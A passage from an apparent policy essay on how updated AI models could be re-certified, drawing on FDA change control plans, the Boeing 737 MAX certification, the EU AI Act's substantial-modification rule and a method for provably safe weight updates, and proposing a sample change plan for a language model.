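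That would be slow for software that its manufacturer retrains every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make the changes it covers without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

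1. A description of a limited number of specific changes, including how often the manufacturer expects to make them.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, so small declines cannot add up unnoticed. A manufacturer that cannot resolve a failed test must record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

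One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies. A retrained version that meets those terms needs no new submission. In another scenario, retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no tests for prediction.

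In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The FDA had approved the retraining as part of the manufacturer's plan, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised. It needs a new submission because the approval also covered the method for judging the results.

The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 version of the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide. The guidance is not binding, but the power to authorise plans comes from the statute.

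### New versions of old aircraft

Aviation regulators let manufacturers build on an earlier approval, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Under the US changed product rule, a modified aircraft must in principle meet current safety standards, not those that applied to the original design. The manufacturer can keep to older standards where the change is not significant, where parts are not affected by it, or where newer standards would add little safety or be impractical. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If a change is so extensive that regulators would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

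The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a certificate that dated from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surfaces further. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and false readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

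Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the wider role of MCAS. That group set training requirements, and as a result of the deception, pilots' manuals and training materials left MCAS out. Boeing had a commercial reason to stress how similar the MAX was to its predecessor, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training.

Many derivative aircraft have flown safely for decades, so the crashes do not show that every new version needs a completely new certificate. The more specific failure was that Boeing gave one component a much larger role and not everyone reconsidered the assumptions that depended on it, including how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a fault. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assessing an agent that only reads files and later letting it run commands without revisiting the assessment. Each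 new permission might look minor, but the original argument would have relied on the agent being able to do little harm.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which do not apply yet, are similar to the FDA's approach. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

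A new assessment does not have to start from scratch. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that analysed these rules in June 2026, cites the Commission's general guide to product law, under which manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. In effect, the EU already accepts amended assessments for other products.

It can be hard to decide which changes the provider foresaw. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the latest year of applications would count, or whether the vendor replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one would. CERRE observes that providers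 can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and so how much reassessment they will face later. A vendor could describe almost every possible change in vague terms so that it counts as foreseen. Requiring specific changes with matching tests, as the FDA does, is a good defence against this.

Another example shows why approving each product separately may not be enough. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another, whose alarm thresholds depend on those estimates, to watch for deterioration after surgery. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it, as its approved plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But nobody tested the warning system with the new estimates, and it may now perform worse.

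CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the substantial modification rules. It suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of these updates amounts to a substantial modification, and weigh this against the extra work for companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project or contributed to it, which may be relevant to its case for leniency, though the periodic check does not favor them.

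### What does not transfer to general-purpose models

Both the FDA and the EU measure changes against an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has none. CERRE acknowledges that the idea of substantial modification cannot apply to general-purpose systems in the same way, because they lack an assessed baseline.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by replacing the list of approved uses with a list of unacceptable harms. The March argument depended on the model being unable to help with certain attacks and on particular safeguards being in place, not on what customers would use the model for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certification specify the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety configuration and the means of access, and define which changes are material enough to require re-evaluation. Like any safety argument, a list of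 harms leaves out those that nobody thought of.

A more serious difference is that an update can give a language model abilities its developer did not intend. In the FDA's example, the monitor needs a new submission because its manufacturer wants to advertise the ability to predict instability. A language model that has learned to plan a biological attack is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises it. A plan for updating a language model must therefore include tests for unintended abilities.

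It is also hard to predict what further training will do, as the Joint Research Centre study acknowledges, but a change control plan does not require such predictions. The FDA asks a manufacturer only to set the tests and withhold any version that fails them, not to prove in advance that retraining will succeed. The plan therefore depends on whether the tests are good enough, which is still hard to determine for language models.

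### A change plan for a language model

The best reply to these objections is that a developer could get approval for a class of updates before making any of them. A plan for the company in the example might look like this, with invented limits:

| Subject | Condition for using the plan |
|---|---|
| Training | Programming and mathematics only, with no data on biology or hacking |
| Dangerous abilities | After worst-case fine-tuning, the model still fails every test attack and laboratory task |
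| Refusals | Dangerous answers rise by less than one percentage point, compared with both the March version and the latest one |
| Surroundings | The same filters, tools and means of access |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if researchers find a better way to draw out hidden abilities |

An update that made answers shorter would fall outside this plan because of its training data, though the company could easily add a category for it. The June version would qualify for the plan but fail the test attacks, so it would need a full assessment. The company would have to agree to that rule before it had a finished product it was eager to sell.

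Developers can record such a plan in documents like OpenAI's proposed safety cases or Anthropic's risk reports. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test already makes a similar comparison, but it excuses a developer from certain duties only after the new model exists. Current commitments can be much vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

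For some properties, mathematics might eventually replace part of the testing. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of possible weights within which a model is certain to keep a chosen property. Let θ be the weights, φ a score for how badly the model does on an example (x, y), and δ the worst acceptable average. The region T contains the current weights and satisfies:

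E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

E means the average over the kind of examples the property concerns. A developer can then train on any data it likes. If the new weights fall outside T, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside. To protect several properties, it keeps the weights within the overlap of their regions.

This method is close to the ideal of an update approved in advance, because the guarantee does not depend on the new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on image recognition, hate speech classification and multilingual adaptation. The guarantees are probabilistic when the average is estimated from a limited sample. A guarantee about the average also gives poor protection against an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works. To certify that a model cannot help make a weapon, a developer would first need to express that requirement as a score.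 Anyone who has the weights can also skip the step that moves them back into the region.

A different weakness of ordinary tests is that an unsafe version can pass by luck. If the chance of that is 5%, a developer that trains 20 unsafe versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes, and might release that one in good faith. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test questions for each. Recording every failure, as the FDA expects, would at least show an auditor how often the developer had tried.

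Lee and colleagues warn that a constantly updated safety case could overwhelm developers with evidence, and that developers lack the common standards and automated tools to manage it at the scale of frontier AI. A plan with five conditions is easier to manage than an argument that changes with every new measurement, so developers would do better to start with the plan.

Someone must also approve the plan. The FDA can refuse to authorise a medical device, but neither the EU nor the US states discussed earlier require a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. For now, the developer would have to approve its own plan or hire an auditor to do so. If the developer published the plan, outsiders could see whether it had loosened the limits just before an important release.

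A published plan could also help the hospital-software company. If the original developer specified which kinds of fine-tuning its safety argument covered, and supplied the refusal test, the company could check its clinical model without knowing how the developer trained the original. The company would still need the developer's help if the model failed.
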